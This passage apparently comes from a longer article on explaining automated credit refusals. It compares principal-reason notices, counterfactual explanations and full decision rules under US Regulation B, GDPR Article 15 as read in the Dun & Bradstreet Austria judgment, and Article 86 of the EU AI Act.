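Contrastive explanations did not protect people from bad advice. When the system was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Their accuracy in these cases was 14%, compared with 29% for people who had no AI support. This was a hard test for explanations that contrasted the advice with the likely choice, because that choice was also wrong whenever the system was. To answer correctly, people had to reject both options and think of a better exercise themselves.

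## Does the law require influential factors or the rule?

Neither US nor EU law gives refused applicants a general right to the decision rule. US law requires lenders to name the main factors behind a refusal. EU law requires an explanation of how an automated system used a person's data, and the EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual statement may be enough.

### Principal reasons in the United States

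The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B contains the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal factor. The lender chooses how many reasons to give, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

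However, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The notice may give the reason as "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. This is less information than a list of importance scores, which have at least a size and a sign. Both versions of Loan 4's lender could send the same notice, listing "loan amount" and "income", although one required a single change and the other required two.

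The notice comes closest to a rule when one factor, such as a past bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal. The lender must then disclose that factor. But the commentary does not require the lender to say that the refusal was automatic, so the applicant may still think a higher income would have helped.

The commentary accepts two methods of choosing the reasons for a system that scores each factor. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors:

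| | Income | Credit history | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 28 | 33 |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | 30 | 35 |

The largest shortfall is in credit history under the first method (13 points) and in income under the second (18 points). A lender who reports only one reason could therefore choose either. In a system like this, a factor's shortfall under the second method is its SHAP value with the sign reversed, so this long-established kind of notice depends on a baseline, as SHAP values do.

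If the factors interact, they have no separate points, so the lender must first decide how to divide the score among them. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it does not explain how to check this for a model with interactions.

An accurate ranked list of the principal factors would satisfy Regulation B even without numbers. A counterfactual would be riskier because it can omit a principal reason. For example, "The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been average" is true of Loan 4 under the 23% threshold, but it leaves out the loan amount, which is probably also a principal reason. A rule would have to include every principal reason, and a rule derived from a surrogate model might also include a factor that the lender's model never used.

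The regulation also distinguishes the lender's decision from a credit score that someone else supplied. Another law requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they relied on, but according to the CFPB's commentary, this disclosure does not replace the reasons for the refusal.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB had published two circulars on how these duties apply to newer systems. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders had to comply even if they used complex algorithms, including artificial intelligence. Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms that lenders use for refusals.

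Neither is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second in the same group. The CFPB's notice left open whether it would restore any of them, describing the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", as quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

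The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars interpreted duties that already existed. The regulation and its commentary make no exception for complicated models. Under an appendix to Regulation B, lenders should still add any factor missing from the sample form, or tick "other" and explain (CustomsMobile copy, last checked for updates in August 2026). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) also advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

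### The logic involved in a European decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 generally lets the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

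When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list was:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

This, together with the phone company's threshold, would have been the decision rule. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a year of scores calculated the same way, so that CK could check the explanation. CK had reason to check it, because the score the agency showed her indicated very good credit standing.

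The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. It did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court was objecting to unreadable explanations, so its reasoning does not exclude a short rule.

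The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That describes a counterfactual explanation, or perhaps several, since "how far" might require more than one example. But the Court left the decision to the Vienna court and did not require counterfactuals.

The judgment therefore most clearly supports giving the refused loan applicant a suitable counterfactual. A readable rule would probably also satisfy it, provided the lender applies that rule. It is doubtful that a ranked list would, because the Austrian court found "equal weighting" inadequate, and that is much like giving income and loan amount 0.5 each. Still, CK's case does not settle whether an accurate and more detailed list would fail, especially since the information she received seemed to contradict the actual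 assessment.

The judgment also leaves a gap between explaining the score and explaining the decision. The Court gives a credit profile as an example of the "result" that must be explained. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, it had held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An agency might therefore explain what would have raised the score, though only the lender knows what score was needed.

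### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This could help an applicant whose loan officer made the final decision after reading a model's recommendation. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

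"Main elements" is closer to the American "principal reasons" than to a rule, so an accurate list of factors and a description of what the system did might satisfy it. A counterfactual alone might not be enough, because it does not describe the system's role. Courts have had little opportunity to interpret the wording because the right is so new.

Article 86 formally applies already, because the AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026 and the article is in a chapter that was not postponed. An amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* covers the changes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027.

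An applicant may not be able to use it yet. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended text on EUR-Lex also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already in use before those rules start to apply, unless the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every private lender's current system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

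In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the European Commission and the EU's data protection board were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. The guidelines may settle some of this, but until the position is clearer, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it.

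### Grounds for contesting a decision

A lender can comply with a duty to explain and still leave the applicant unable to find a mistake. Suppose the lender's rule is "if income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000, refuse". An applicant earns 35,000 and owes 12,000, but the lender has recorded the income as 25,000. The table shows which explanations would reveal the error:

| Explanation | Does it reveal the error? |
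|---|---|
| The main factors were income and debt | No |
| With an income of 30,000, you would have been approved | Yes, because the applicant earns more than that |
| With a debt of 10,000, you would have been approved | No |
| The full rule | Yes |

Both counterfactuals are true, so the applicant's chance of contesting the decision depends on which one the lender sends. In the EU, the applicant could also find the error by asking for a copy of the data, a separate right under Article 15.

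Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan made a more general criticism in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They treat counterfactual explanations and principal reasons as variants of the same thing, because both highlight a few features and withhold the rest, which gives the lender much power over what the applicant learns. They also argue that such explanations help only under assumptions that are easy to overlook. For example, a change in a feature must correspond to something the person can do, the change must not harm other parts of the person's life, and the model must stay the same in the meantime.

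These assumptions matter most to someone who wants to qualify next time. Someone who contests a decision needs grounds for objecting, which even the full rule may not provide. A rule can show that the lender refuses people under 25, but a rule about postcodes does not show whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. Finding that out would require data on how the rule affects different groups.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that explanations under Article 86 must help people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain one.

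BEUC bases part of its argument on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. The right in Article 86 has a similar purpose to the one in that judgment, but its wording supports the argument less well, because it refers to the "main elements" of a decision and not to the logic involved. A better choice between lists, counterfactuals and rules would also not be enough to satisfy BEUC's proposal, since none of them describes how the lender tested its system or whether the loan officer was free to disagree with it.

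### Trade secrets and gaming

Lenders have two main arguments against disclosing the whole rule. The first is that competitors could copy a scoring model that is expensive to develop. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy when it declined to tell CK more.

The Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets can limit what an applicant sees, but not that they justify refusing all information. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court also held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This could help someone in CK's position even if she never saw the formula, because a court could check whether the agency's explanation matched its calculation.

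How much an explanation reveals about a model depends on its form. A single counterfactual reveals little about the rest of the model, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals. Importance scores can reveal much more. For a linear model, someone can work out almost the entire formula from one set of SHAP values and the features' averages. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders face a conflict, since making explanations more useful also makes the model harder to keep secret.

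The other argument is that applicants could game a published rule. If a lender approves everyone who reports an income of at least 30,000, some people earning 28,000 may claim to earn 30,000. Others could move a debt to a relative for a week. Their scores would improve without any change in their risk of default, and the model would become less accurate for everyone.

The argument that applicants would game a disclosed rule is stronger for some features than for others. Applicants can exaggerate an income that nobody checks, but they cannot easily alter a credit agency's record of their missed payments. An applicant who permanently pays off a debt has not gamed the system, because the lender wants borrowers to owe less. A lender could therefore disclose the cut-offs for features that it verifies and be more cautious about the others. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court considered trade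 secrets and other people's personal data as reasons for withholding information, but it did not address gaming.
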